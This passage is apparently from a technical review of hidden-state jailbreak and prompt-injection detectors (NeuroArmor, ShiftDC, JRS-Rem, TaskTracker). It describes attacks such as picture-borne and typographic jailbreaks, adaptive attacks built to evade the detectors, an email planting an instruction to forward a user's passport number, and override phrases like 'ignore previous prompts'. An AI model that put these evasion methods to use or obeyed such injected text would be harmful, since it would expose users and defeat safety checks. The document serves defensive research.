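1. The **projection gap** is the difference between the prompt's position and the average position of its rewrites b₁, b₂ and b₃:

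   δ(x) = |c(x) − (c(b₁) + c(b₂) + c(b₃)) / 3|

2. The **cosine gap** is the same calculation with c replaced by the cosine similarity between each hidden state and v. This removes the effect of the hidden state's length.
3. The **dispersion** measures how widely the four hidden states are spread.

The first two features measure movement along the safety direction, so only the dispersion can detect a change that doesn't move the prompt along it.

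A one-class classifier combines the features, learning a normal range from examples of one kind and flagging anything outside it. Of its 5,215 training examples, 5,175 came from the safe rewrites and only 40 from ordinary harmless prompts. The normal range therefore mostly reflects how safe rewrites of a harmful topic differ from one another, and an ordinary question may differ from its rewrites in other ways.

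### One prompt, step by step

The figures below for the prompt and its rewrites are invented. The thresholds are the published ones for Llama-3-8B, and each is the 95th percentile of the reference data.

| Measure | Prompt | Rewrites | Average of rewrites | Gap | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position along v | 0.05 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.416 |
| Cosine similarity with v | 0.02 | 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.165 |

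Both gaps exceed their thresholds, so the prompt is a moderate outlier. Gaps of more than 0.562 and 0.198 would make it a severe outlier, which is enough to trigger a correction. A moderate outlier needs further evidence, for example from the one-class classifier. Suppose the classifier also marks this prompt as unusual.

The system now adds up a severity score. It gives 1 point for having two warning signals instead of one, 1.5 for the classifier's result and 1.5 for the moderate outlier, a total of 4. At this level it pushes the hidden state along the safety direction by 22% of the state's length:

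h′ = h + 0.22 · ‖h‖ · v

The length is 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5, so the push adds 0.55 and moves the position from 0.05 to 0.60, slightly beyond the rewrites' average.

The system also scores the text for phrases typical of jailbreaks, such as an instruction to ignore the model's policies. If this prompt scored 2 points for such phrases, they would also count as a third warning signal, and the severity would rise to 7. The system would then blend the hidden state with μ, the average hidden state of the rewrites:

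h̃ = h + α · ‖h‖ · v

h′ = (1 − β) · h̃ + β · μ

At this severity, α is about 0.32 and β is 0.42. The position first rises to 0.85, then blending lowers it to 0.72. Unlike the simple push, blending also moves the rest of the hidden state 42% of the way towards the rewrites, so it brings in some of their content and wording.

NeuroArmor has two routes for prompts that trigger the detector. The refusal route steers the model towards declining, while the helpful recovery route, for harmless prompts that look suspicious, steers it towards a useful answer on the same topic. Lin and colleagues give numerical rules for choosing between kinds of correction, but describe the choice between the two routes only in words. In a multi-turn conversation, the system keeps the earlier turns and replaces the next reply with a safe continuation.

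### Results on Llama-3 and Gemma

Lin and colleagues tested 2,416 malicious and 2,925 harmless prompts on Llama-3-8B. Attack success again counts every malicious prompt whose final answer the system does not block, and false positives include the model's own refusals.

| Defence | Attack success | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.56% | 30.26% |
| NeuroArmor | 1.57% | 22.05% |
| Steering along the safety direction, without rewrites | 23.92% | 33.54% |
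| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | 26.61% | 9.61% |

NeuroArmor reduced the number of successful attacks from 1,004 to 38. GPT-4 classified 21 of the answers as operationally harmful, down from 620. Llama Guard's false positive rate of 9.61% is probably not comparable with the others. A filter in front of Llama-3 can't make the model refuse less often, so this rate presumably leaves out the model's own refusals.

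Requests in Zulu and requests encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, account for 581 of the 1,004 original successes, and both are easily recognised. Steering without rewrites already cut the Base64 successes from 300 to one. The rewrites made more difference for IJP, a set of jailbreaks collected from the internet. Steering alone reduced IJP's success rate only from 66.0% to 61.3%, while NeuroArmor reduced it to 8.7%. Of the 38 attacks that still succeeded against NeuroArmor, 26 came from IJP and 11 from PAIR. In a separate test of 600 attacks spread over several turns, NeuroArmor lowered the success rate from 83.7% to 13.8%.

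The false positives are even more concentrated, with 630 of the remaining 645 coming from OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that models often refuse. Llama-3 blocked 65.4% of this collection without a defence and 47.8% with NeuroArmor. On the other 1,606 harmless prompts, NeuroArmor reduced the number blocked from 23 to 15, which is 0.9% of those prompts. The overall false-positive rate of 22% therefore depends heavily on the share of hard prompts in the test, and it could be much lower in a product with ordinary users. The detector also never triggered on three standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

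Results on Google's Gemma-2-9B were similar. Attack success fell from 53.5% to 1.9%, and false positives fell from 41.4% to 26.5% across the three harmless collections combined. Attacks over several turns remained harder to stop, and 26.2% of them succeeded.

NeuroArmor took 1.20 times as long as the undefended model. The model processes the rewrites without generating answers to them, so they take much less time than the copies in SmoothLLM, each of which needs its own answer.

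### What the rewrites contribute

To find out which parts matter, Lin and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version | Attack success | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.57% | 22.05% |
| Detection without correction | 39.43% | 33.44% |
| Correction of every prompt, without detection | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| Detector without rewrites | 30.32% | 34.33% |
| Correction along the safety direction only | 23.48% | 35.29% |

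Correcting every prompt made the model refuse everything, so the detector is essential. Removing the rewrites eliminated most of the protection. This result is the best evidence that a reference made for each prompt helps, although the removal may have weakened the correction as well as the detector.

Attack success fell from 4.80% with one rewrite to 2.40% with two and 1.57% with three, but using five lowered it only slightly more, to 1.48%.

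The false positive rates are harder to explain. When Lin and colleagues removed any one of three corrections, the rate was between 35.4% and 35.5%. One was an adjustment that the main system's rules never select, so removing it should have changed nothing. The reduced versions probably differed from the full system in some other way too, so it is unclear which component reduced false positives from 30% to 22%.

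The choice of layer raises a similar question:

| Layer used | Attack success | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Eighth from the end | 17.20% | 5.10% |
| Fourth from the end | 12.60% | 5.70% |
| Second from the end | 10.30% | 6.00% |
| Last | 1.57% | 22.05% |

Correcting at the last layer gives the strongest protection and blocks about four times as many harmless prompts as correcting at the other layers. But the undefended model already blocks 30.26% of the harmless prompts in the main test. Either a correction at an earlier layer turned most of those refusals into answers, or the layer tests used different prompts. The table supports a trade-off between safety and usefulness, but the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

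### The role of the text rules

Hidden states are only part of NeuroArmor's evidence. A prompt with enough jailbreak phrases and one of the high-risk words can trigger the detector even if all three features are normal. A conversation that scores high enough on a separate scale for gradual escalation can do the same. The word list also helps choose the rewrites, and the text scores affect the strength and type of correction.

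These rules are reasonable in a product, but they make the scientific claim harder to assess. Lin and colleagues did not test the text rules alone, or the hidden-state features without them. The version without rewrites offers indirect evidence. If it kept the text rules, those rules did little by themselves, because 30% of attacks still succeeded. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully separated the effect of the rewrites from the effects of the templates and thresholds.

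Because the templates remove the request itself, a plainly worded harmful question can differ from its rewrites as much as a jailbreak does. NeuroArmor is therefore best understood as a test of whether a prompt resembles safe discussion of its own topic, and drift here means how far the prompt departs from such discussion.

### Attackers who know the detector

Lin and colleagues also tested four kinds of adaptive attack:

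| Attack | Success on Llama-3 | Success on Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording that takes the detector into account | 8.4% | 12.2% |
| Attack prepared for the detector on a different model | 10.1% | 14.3% |
| Conversation that keeps its hidden states close to the reference | 13.5% | 18.9% |
| Search for a suffix with full access to the detector | 15.6% | 21.8% |

All four attacks succeeded more often than the static ones, which succeeded 1.57% of the time on Llama-3 and 1.90% on Gemma. The strongest succeeded about ten times as often on either model. These rates are still well below those for undefended models in the main test, though that test used different attacks. Lin and colleagues don't report search budgets or numbers of prompts for these tests, so the results show that the detector can fail but shouldn't be taken as an upper limit on how often it will. The cross-model result suggests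 that keeping one model's internals secret gives only limited protection.

### Comparing a prompt with a fixed population

Most other hidden-state detectors for language models use a fixed reference instead of rewrites. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), for example, measures how far a prompt is from the centre of each known group of prompts, then calculates what share of the group's own members are at least as far away. If 2 in 100 are, the prompt's p-value for that group is about 0.02, so it would be an unusual member.

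Such detectors can fail on data unlike their training data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states. Their accuracy exceeded 98% on prompts like those in training but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on prompts from other datasets.

A fixed signal can also weaken under the attack it is meant to detect. In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a list of refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot", then measured how strongly each layer of a vision-language model pointed towards them. Averaged over four datasets, the AUC was between 0.83 and 0.92, depending on the model. But indirectly worded harmful requests produced a weaker refusal signal than direct ones, and the signal peaked later in the network. When Tehabsim and colleagues adapted the method to text, its AUC on Llama-3 was only 0.59. With a threshold meant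 to flag 5% of harmless prompts, it caught 8.5% of attacks.

Separating a prompt's goal from its framing is one way to reduce the influence of topic while keeping a fixed reference. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to split a hidden state into a goal part and a framing part, using pairs of prompts that shared either the goal or the framing but not both. Their detector, FrameShield, compares only the framing part with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags anything beyond the 95th percentile.

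FrameShield's accuracy ranged from 74% to 94% across eight models when Farzam and colleagues chose the best layer for each. An earlier detector scored between 59% and 75% on the same test. The separation of framing from goal was incomplete. On Llama-3-8B, a prompt's framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing part, and its goal explained 18%.

The jailbreak family SAA, which attaches a suffix to a harmful request, shows most clearly what a reference made for each prompt can add. MTK, the detector with 1,600 stored prompts, counts the malicious examples that are closer to a new prompt than its nearest harmless ones. Tehabsim and colleagues tested it on 850 different requests in the SAA format. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of them with the suffix and 96.9% without it, because the suffix had made the harmful requests look normal compared with the stored prompts.

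NeuroArmor's rewrites mostly leave such a suffix out, so its effect becomes part of the measured difference. On Llama-3, SAA's success rate fell from 21.3% to zero in 300 attempts. The two results can't be compared directly, because NeuroArmor's figure counts the model's own refusals and NeuroArmor blocks harmless prompts more often. A fair comparison would run both detectors on the same prompts at the same false positive rate.

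NeuroArmor also has fixed parts, including the safety direction, the stored topics and the thresholds. Tehabsim and colleagues found that a different random selection of stored prompts could change MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral from 0% to 100%. Lin and colleagues report one reference set for each model, so it is unknown how much their results depend on that choice.

Some methods also use a fixed population to correct the model. Kadali and Papalexakis looked for layers where a prompt's hidden states resembled those of known jailbreaks, and had the model skip those layers. This blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. The test used a version of Llama 3.1 with its safety training disabled, so the result is weak evidence of how much protection the method would add to a model that already refuses most attacks.

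### How much harmless rewording moves a hidden state

A reference made for each prompt reduces the effect of topic, but differences in wording remain. Suppose wording shifts each text's position along the safety direction at random, with a standard deviation of σ. If the shifts are independent, the difference between a prompt and the average of K rewrites has a standard deviation of

σ · √(1 + 1/K)

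Suppose wording shifts each hidden state independently, with standard deviation σ. The difference between a harmless prompt's hidden state and the average of its rewrites then has a standard deviation of 1.41σ with one rewrite, 1.15σ with three and 1.10σ with five. More rewrites can't bring it below σ, because averaging them doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's own wording. A threshold low enough to catch small attacks will therefore also flag some harmless prompts with unusual phrasing. Rewrites from similar templates reduce the standard deviation less, since their shifts are not independent.

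How much rewording a prompt changes its hidden states depends on the layer. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) compared the hidden states of sentences and their paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. Its similarity score is 0 for unrelated sets of hidden states and 1 when the nearest neighbours match exactly. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the middle, and the score dropped again at the last layer. *TokDrift* (2025) found the same late drop in a Qwen model for computer code rewritten without changing what it did.

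NeuroArmor takes its measurements at the last layer, where harmless wording differences grow again, which may contribute to its higher false positive rate there. Grammar may also contribute, because NeuroArmor's templates can resemble one another grammatically, while a user's prompt usually has a different structure. Combining the last six tokens, Acevedo and colleagues found that sentences with the same grammatical pattern but unrelated meanings had a similarity above 0.7 at every layer.

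*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It examined how hidden states in Llama-3-8B change when a question about a story asks for its emotion instead of its topic. A description of this change fitted to one wording of the question also worked for other wordings at most layers. The question's meaning thus affects the hidden states fairly consistently across wordings, at least on average over many stories. But a detector has to judge individual prompts, which can differ from the average.

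*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gives a small example. Llama-3.2-3B was given five wordings of a request to count repeated items, for which the correct answer was 10. Two wordings produced 10, two produced 8 and one produced 14. Just before one of the late layers, the hidden state pointed to 10 for two of the wordings, but only one of them led to the right answer. The other correct answer came from a run whose state pointed to 8. Comparing two prompts' hidden states at one layer therefore may not show whether they will produce the same answer.

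Paraphrasing a question can also change whether a model answers it correctly. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), the later layers moved towards the correct answer for one wording of a question, but towards a wrong answer for an equivalent wording. Some drift between harmless versions of a prompt therefore reflects a real change in the model's behaviour, and a detector cannot treat all of it as measurement noise.

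A direction learned from one set of wordings may not work on another. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a direction meant to track honesty. Its AUC was at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording but 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases (0.5 is chance). The models had been fine-tuned on wrong answers, so safety directions might not fail as badly, and NeuroArmor's direction did help on new prompts. The result is still a reason to test any such direction on rewordings of the same requests.

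Even typos can disturb a probe. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi found that an ordinary typo rotated the hidden state at the edited token by 43 to 56 degrees (a cosine similarity of about 0.56 to 0.73). Most of this effect disappeared within about ten tokens. About three common typos per message lowered one probe's detection rate by 12 percentage points at a 1% false positive rate, and adjusting the threshold could not fully recover the loss. Combining readings from several tokens nearly eliminated the problem when the typos were in one place, but only reduced it when they were spread through the message.

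Giving every prompt the same ending may make hidden-state readings more consistent. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed each prompt with a short instruction asking the model to classify it, and read the hidden state at the end of that instruction. They tested each probe on datasets left out of its training. The instruction improved AUC in 22 of 27 model-dataset combinations, with average gains of up to about four points. On two of the three models, the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign" for ranking prompts. A shared ending would also let NeuroArmor compare a prompt and its rewrites at identical tokens, which Lin and colleagues did not test.

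## Can a caption correct the drift that an image causes?

Many vision-language models consist of a chat model with an image encoder attached. The chat model processes the encoder's output alongside the tokens of the user's request. It has often learned to refuse harmful requests through text-only training, which works less well when the input includes an image.

In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested five open models with and without the pictures in VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful requests. Each request comes with a harmless picture that isn't needed to answer it. Four of the models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the pictures, but all five did so nearly 100% of the time without them.

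The content of a picture has little effect on how often the model answers unsafely. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model built on Vicuna, the same requests with and without pictures. It gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the requests as plain text, 61.5% with the original pictures, and 56.9% with blank pictures. Liu and colleagues suggest that because developers train the image encoder and the chat model separately, adding any picture moves the hidden states out of the region that safety training covered.

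An attacker can also move the harmful part of the request into the picture, so that the text is harmless on its own. In an example from Zou and colleagues, "How to make a bomb?" becomes "How to make this product?" with a picture of a bomb.

### Which way the picture moves the hidden state

Zou and colleagues compared each request that included a picture with a text-only version that replaced the picture with a caption. The model under test wrote the caption after seeing the request. The harmful requests came from MM-SafetyBench, a test set covering 13 kinds of sensitive request, and the safe ones came from LLaVA's training data.

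The classifiers separated safe from unsafe text with about 90% accuracy, but reached only about 65% when trained and tested on requests with pictures, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers trained on text and tested on requests with pictures did slightly worse, at about 60%, and most of their errors were unsafe requests labelled as safe. They labelled about 95% of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones.

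To measure this bias directly, Zou and colleagues used text to compute a safety direction, which points from harmful requests to safe ones. They calculated the average drift between the caption and picture versions and its cosine similarity with this direction. The similarity was above 0.7 for attacks that succeeded and below 0.2 for attacks that failed. Blank pictures also moved harmful requests towards the safe side.

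Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation Revision*, found a similar failure in a different part of the network, the attention heads, which combine information from different tokens. They trained classifiers on the outputs of individual heads. About 85% of the classifiers trained on text stayed above 80% accuracy on a second collection of text, but nearly all fell to chance on requests with pictures. This confirms that text-based safety signals transfer poorly to pictures, but it doesn't show which way the hidden states move.

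### Removing only the safety part

Zou and colleagues presented their correction, ShiftDC, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. It uses the caption version of a request as the reference. Unlike NeuroArmor's safe rewrites, which leave out the harmful request, the caption has to keep whatever is harmful in the picture.

The defender first computes the safety direction s for each layer, using text requests only. For each new request, the procedure is then:

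1. Have the model write a caption for the picture.
2. Run the model on the request with the picture, and record the last token's hidden state x at each layer.
3. Run it on the request with the caption instead, and record the hidden state t.
4. Subtract the two to get the drift, m = x − t.
5. Project the drift on the safety direction: p = (m · s / ‖s‖²) s.
6. Subtract only that part from the picture's hidden state: x̂ = x − p.

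Suppose the text state t is (1, 0), the image state x is (0.6, 0.8) and the safety direction s is (0, 1). The drift is

m = (0.6, 0.8) − (1, 0) = (−0.4, 0.8)

Only its second number lies along the safety direction, so p = (0, 0.8). The corrected state is

x̂ = (0.6, 0.8) − (0, 0.8) = (0.6, 0)

Replacing the image state with the text state would also remove the safety drift, but the result would be (1, 0), which loses the change of −0.4 in the first number too. In a real model, that part of the drift can encode colours, textures and the positions of objects, which the caption may not mention.

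The corrected state always has the same position along the safety direction as the text state:

x̂ · s = x · s − (x − t) · s = t · s

ShiftDC therefore makes a request look as safe or unsafe, along this one axis, as its caption version does. It does not separately assess whether the request is harmful.

The choice of layers also matters. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, correction worked best when it started in the middle layers, and the code that Zou and colleagues released corrects layers 10 to 31. Correcting all 32 layers worked worst, perhaps because early layers have no clear safety direction. Many attacks still succeeded when only the last ten layers were corrected.

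### Results on harmful pictures

The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B. In a typographic attack, the harmful words appear as text in the picture. FigStep is a separate set of such attacks, with headings such as "Steps to" that prompt the model to complete a list. In the "caption only" column, the model receives the caption instead of the picture.

| Attack | No defence | Caption only | ShiftDC |
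|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, generated pictures | 45.4% | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, typographic | 69.3% | 43.0% | 39.7% |
| MM-SafetyBench, both combined | 70.5% | 48.8% | 43.6% |
| FigStep | 62.4% | 9.7% | 8.5% |

The MM-SafetyBench averages combine two different results. ShiftDC cut the average success rate of typographic attacks from 52.7% to 9.6% in the eight of 13 categories that are clearly harmful, such as fraud and malware. The rate stayed between 95% and 98% in four others, which cover legal, financial and health advice and government decisions. A safe answer in these four might say that the model isn't qualified to advise. LLaVA rarely gives such an answer even when the request is plain text, so moving the hidden state back to its text position can't help.

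Zou and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the answer contained any phrase on a list that includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "However", "avoid", "illegal" and "important to note". A complete set of hacking instructions that ends with a reminder that hacking is illegal would count as a refusal. The true success rates could be higher both with and without the defence. If the correction makes the model add more warnings to harmful answers, some of the measured improvement isn't real.

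On the eight clearly harmful categories, plain-text versions of the requests succeeded 22.5% of the time, more than twice as often as typographic attacks did against ShiftDC. A method that only moves the hidden state back to its text position would not obviously be safer than plain text. The caption version is worded differently from the plain-text question, which may explain part of the gap. The corrections may also add up, because the residual stream carries each layer's correction forward, and subtracting the full original drift again at later layers would push the state past the text position. Zou and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

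The correction had little effect on how well LLaVA answered ordinary questions about pictures. Its score on MM-Vet, a test with open-ended answers, went from 30.5 to 30.4, and its scores on the two parts of MME, a yes-or-no test, changed by less than one point. Answering from the caption alone lowered the MM-Vet score to 25.4. The correction raised the average time per MM-SafetyBench answer from 0.34 to 0.60 seconds, mostly because the model has to write a caption first.

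### Answering from the caption, or subtracting a blank picture

The caption-only results come from a simplified version of ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"), a defence that Gou and colleagues introduced in March 2024. The full version first has the model answer the request normally, then asks it whether that answer is harmful. If the model replies no, the user gets the original answer. Otherwise, the model captions the picture and answers again without the picture, with an added instruction to be "HARMLESS and ETHICAL".

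In the self-check, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly classified over 95% of 1,000 of its own answers as safe or unsafe, with or without the picture. Because of this check, ECSO keeps the picture for most ordinary requests. Zou and colleagues left out the check and captioned every picture, so their test probably overstates how much ECSO harms answers to ordinary requests.

In Gou and colleagues' own test, ECSO raised the share of harmless answers to typographic attacks from 48.1% to 90.3%, averaged over the eight clearly harmful categories. GPT-4 judged the answers, and people verified its judgements. Plain-text requests without the added instruction got harmless answers 81.9% of the time. Gou and colleagues credit the instruction for ECSO's higher rate, so captioning doesn't account for all of ECSO's protection.

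Liu and colleagues' method, CMRM (cross-modality representation manipulation), needs no caption. It estimates the general effect of adding a picture by comparing the request alone with the same request and a blank or corrupted picture:

x̂ = x + α(t − b)

Here t is the hidden state for the request alone, b is the one for the request with the blank picture, and α sets the strength of the correction. To continue the example, suppose b is (0.9, 0.6) and α is 1. Then

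x̂ = (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 0) − (0.9, 0.6) = (0.7, 0.2)

CMRM removes the blank picture's whole effect, including the part unrelated to safety. It leaves what the specific picture adds, so some movement towards the safe side can remain (0.2 in this example). On VLSafe, CMRM lowered LLaVA's unsafe answers from 61.5% to 3.2%, while accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 68.0% to 66.1%. In VLSafe, however, the harmful request is already in the text. When the harm is in the picture, the request alone may look innocent, so t is a poor measure of how unsafe the request and picture are together.

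### When the caption is a poor reference

ShiftDC has a similar problem if the caption leaves out the harmful content. Suppose the caption in the example describes a weapon as "a metal object on a table", and the text state becomes (1, 0.7) instead of (1, 0). The drift along the safety direction is now only 0.1, and the corrected state is (0.6, 0.7). The request still looks safe, and the model will probably answer it. A caption that makes a harmless picture sound dangerous would instead make a safe request look unsafe.

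The model under attack also writes the caption, so a picture that misleads the model when it answers may mislead it in the same way when it describes the picture. An attacker who knows about the defence could look for pictures that produce harmless captions. Zou and colleagues did not report testing such an attack.

In *SafeCap*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well captions support safe answers in newer models. They compared three procedures: answering directly, writing a caption and then answering with the image still available, and passing the caption to a separate text-only model. The table shows average scores on five safety tests before any additional training, with higher scores meaning safer answers. The base models have not been trained to follow instructions.

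| Model | Direct answer | Caption first | Text-only model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 51.2 | 42.0 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.0 | 50.4 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B base | 35.0 | 41.7 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B base | 38.3 | 40.4 | 42.8 |

Captions improved safety in the base models but reduced it in the two instruction-following models. The results in the last column also depend on which text-only model is used. After Ma and colleagues trained the captioner, replacing the 4-billion-parameter text model with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the average by 4.7 points, even though the captions were the same.

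The training rewards safe and useful final answers, as well as detailed captions from which the separate text model reaches the same conclusion about safety. Training raised the caption-first score of the 4B base model from 40.4 to 59.4, and that of the instruction-tuned 4B model from 50.4 to 57.1, almost exactly the score the untrained model achieved by answering directly. None of these experiments tested ShiftDC, which uses the caption only as a reference, but they show that a caption from an untrained model isn't necessarily a safer description of the request.

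### A competing explanation

Wei, Li and colleagues dispute Zou and colleagues' account in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (March 2026). They argue that the models do detect the harm but fail to refuse.

Wei and colleagues object mainly to the data. When an attacker replaces "hack into personal devices" with "perform this activity" and adds a picture, both the wording and the type of input change, so either could cause the failure. Some harms, such as fraud and privacy violations, are also hard to show in a picture. Wei and colleagues therefore kept the harmful request in the text and added a related picture. In three models, classifiers from the middle layers onwards could separate harmless requests, refused attacks and successful attacks almost perfectly. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings.

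This is good evidence that a picture can prevent a refusal even when the model's hidden states still encode the harm. Gou and colleagues' self-check supports this, since LLaVA could usually identify its own unsafe answers. But a classifier can easily detect a harmful request when the harm is stated in the text, so the classifier result doesn't show that models encode harm that appears only in a picture. The evidence from warnings is also weaker than it looks, because the keyword list includes general phrases such as "please note that". The two explanations may apply to different attacks.

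Wei and colleagues' correction, JRS-Rem, uses the request without its picture as the reference, so it needs no caption. It also replaces the safety direction with a jailbreak direction, d, which points from the average hidden state of refused attacks to that of successful ones. If more than a fifth of the drift's length lies along d, JRS-Rem removes that part:

x̂ = x − ((x − t) · d) d

where d has length 1. To check that this direction affects behaviour, they pushed the hidden states of refused requests along it. Depending on the strength of the push, 68% to 80% of the requests then succeeded. Pushes of the same size in a random direction made at most 1.6% succeed.

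They also retested the earlier methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They counted an attack as successful if at least two of three judges (a keyword list and two safety classifiers) classified it that way. HADES is another set of harmful requests with pictures. All the attacks below combine a generated picture with written words.

| Test | No defence | ECSO without self-check | CMRM | ShiftDC | JRS-Rem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
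| HADES, harmful text | 84.9% | 31.6% | 74.5% | 72.9% | 12.4% |
| HADES, harm only in picture | 67.0% | 44.1% | 52.6% | 60.4% | 35.3% |
| MM-SafetyBench, harmful text | 81.4% | 23.1% | 48.7% | 45.7% | 11.7% |
| MM-SafetyBench, harm only in picture | 67.2% | 26.8% | 30.1% | 38.3% | 19.1% |
| MME score (higher is better) | 1,754.9 | 1,505.9 | 679.8 | 1,573.0 | 1,754.9 |

The fourth row is the closest match to Zou and colleagues' experiment. They reported that ShiftDC reduced the attack success rate from 70.5% to 43.6%, and the retest roughly reproduces this result despite the different judges. The alternative, answering from captions, left only 26.8% of attacks successful in the retest, compared with 48.8% in their experiment. ShiftDC also lowered the MME score by about 10% in the retest, but did not lower it in the original.

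ShiftDC may have done poorly on HADES partly because Wei and colleagues computed its safety direction from MM-SafetyBench, while they computed the direction for their own method, JRS-Rem, from HADES. However, JRS-Rem worked almost as well on HADES with a direction from MM-SafetyBench, with 13.2% of attacks succeeding. The ranking of the methods also varies by model. On ShareGPT4V, another open model, ShiftDC cut the success rate of HADES attacks with harmful text from 71.7% to 26.5%.

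Wei and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack on JRS-Rem. The attacker had full access to the model and the defence, and could replace the top quarter of every picture with the same pattern. The attacker searched for a pattern that produced compliant answers, with a penalty for drift large enough to trigger the correction. A pattern designed without considering the defence succeeded on 79% of 100 requests against the undefended model and 12% with JRS-Rem. Patterns designed against the defence succeeded on 14%, 6% and 12%, depending on the strength of the penalty.

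These low rates are encouraging but cover only one kind of attack. Two of the three informed searches did no better than the uninformed pattern, which suggests that the search missed the strongest attacks. A separate pattern for each picture would also give the attacker more freedom.

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) compute several harmful directions in advance, separately for picture and text tokens, instead of using a reference for each request. They then remove these directions from the hidden states in the middle layers. In two newer open models, this lowered attack success from 25–40% to below 10%, but also lowered scores on ordinary tasks by 2% to 8%.

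Most of the evidence for ShiftDC comes from older models, and some newer ones resist these attacks much better without any correction. Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to only 2.4% of Wei and colleagues' HADES attacks, compared with 84.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. But other attacks still work. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models and found that safety training on text doesn't automatically carry over to harmful requests in pictures.

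## How is drift detected when a model reads untrusted text?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email from a travel agency, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the email to forward the user's passport number to a stranger. The defender can record the model's hidden state after it reads the user's request but before it reads the email, then measure how the email changes that state. The recorded state serves as a trusted reference, so the defender doesn't need to create one by paraphrasing or cleaning any text.

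Abdelnabi and colleagues turned this idea into a detector called TaskTracker, which they first posted in 2024.

### The state before and after the email

TaskTracker runs the model once on the user's request alone and once on the request followed by the email. Both times, it wraps the text in a priming prompt that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out and supplies the first words of that list. The model never writes the list. TaskTracker reads the hidden state of the last token, just before the answer would begin, when the state should reflect what the model takes its instructions to be. The drift at layer l is

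dₗ = hₗ(request + email) − hₗ(request)

Abdelnabi and colleagues also let models write the list and read the result, but the models often gave vague answers or invented requests.

Even a harmless email produces some drift, because it gives the model new information. Suppose the hidden state is (1.0, 0.2) before the model reads an email. A long harmless email moves it to (2.4, 0.3), and an email with a hidden instruction moves it to (1.8, 1.1). The differences are (1.4, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.9), and their lengths are 1.40 and 1.20. The harmless email therefore looks more suspicious if we judge by length alone.

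TaskTracker therefore learns from training examples which differences matter. Its simpler version is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the difference by a learned weight and adds the results. If the first number in the example reflects the subject of the text and the second reflects instructions, training should put most of the weight on the second. With weights of 0 and 1, the two emails score 0.1 and 0.9.

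The other version is a small neural network that converts each hidden state into a list of 1,024 numbers. It trains on sets of three states: one for the request alone, one for a request with clean text, and one for a request with text that contains an instruction. Training pulls the first two together and pushes the third away. To check a new email, TaskTracker converts the states from before and after the model reads it, and flags the email if the two results are too far apart.

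### Training on harmless instructions, testing on attacks

The training set had 418,110 clean examples and as many poisoned ones. Most paired a question with a Wikipedia paragraph, and the poisoned ones had an extra instruction at the beginning, middle or end of the paragraph. These instructions were ordinary requests, such as trivia questions and translation tasks. Abdelnabi and colleagues left out jailbreaks and malicious requests so that the probes would have to learn to recognise stray instructions instead of memorising known attacks.

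The test set had 31,134 examples of each kind. The injected instructions were coding tasks, harmful requests and published jailbreaks, often introduced by phrases such as "ignore previous prompts". The table gives the linear probe's AUC at the first layer and at the best layer tested.

| Model | First layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.724 | 0.998 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.701 | 0.999 |
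| Llama-3 8B | 0.738 | 0.994 |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.616 | 0.996 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.829 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.668 | 0.994 |

A detector with an AUC of 0.99 can still be impractical, because AUC only measures how often a random poisoned text scores higher than a random clean one. If 1% of clean emails scored higher than every attack and the rest scored lower than every attack, the AUC would be 0.99, but any threshold with a false positive rate below 1% would miss every attack.

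Performance was lower on a private set of about 13,000 harder examples, which included very long documents, computer code and several languages. The Phi-3 14B probe had an AUC of 0.934 on this set, and 0.989 after retraining on similar data. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a commercial detector that reads only the text, scored 0.959, and its developers had also trained it on similar data.

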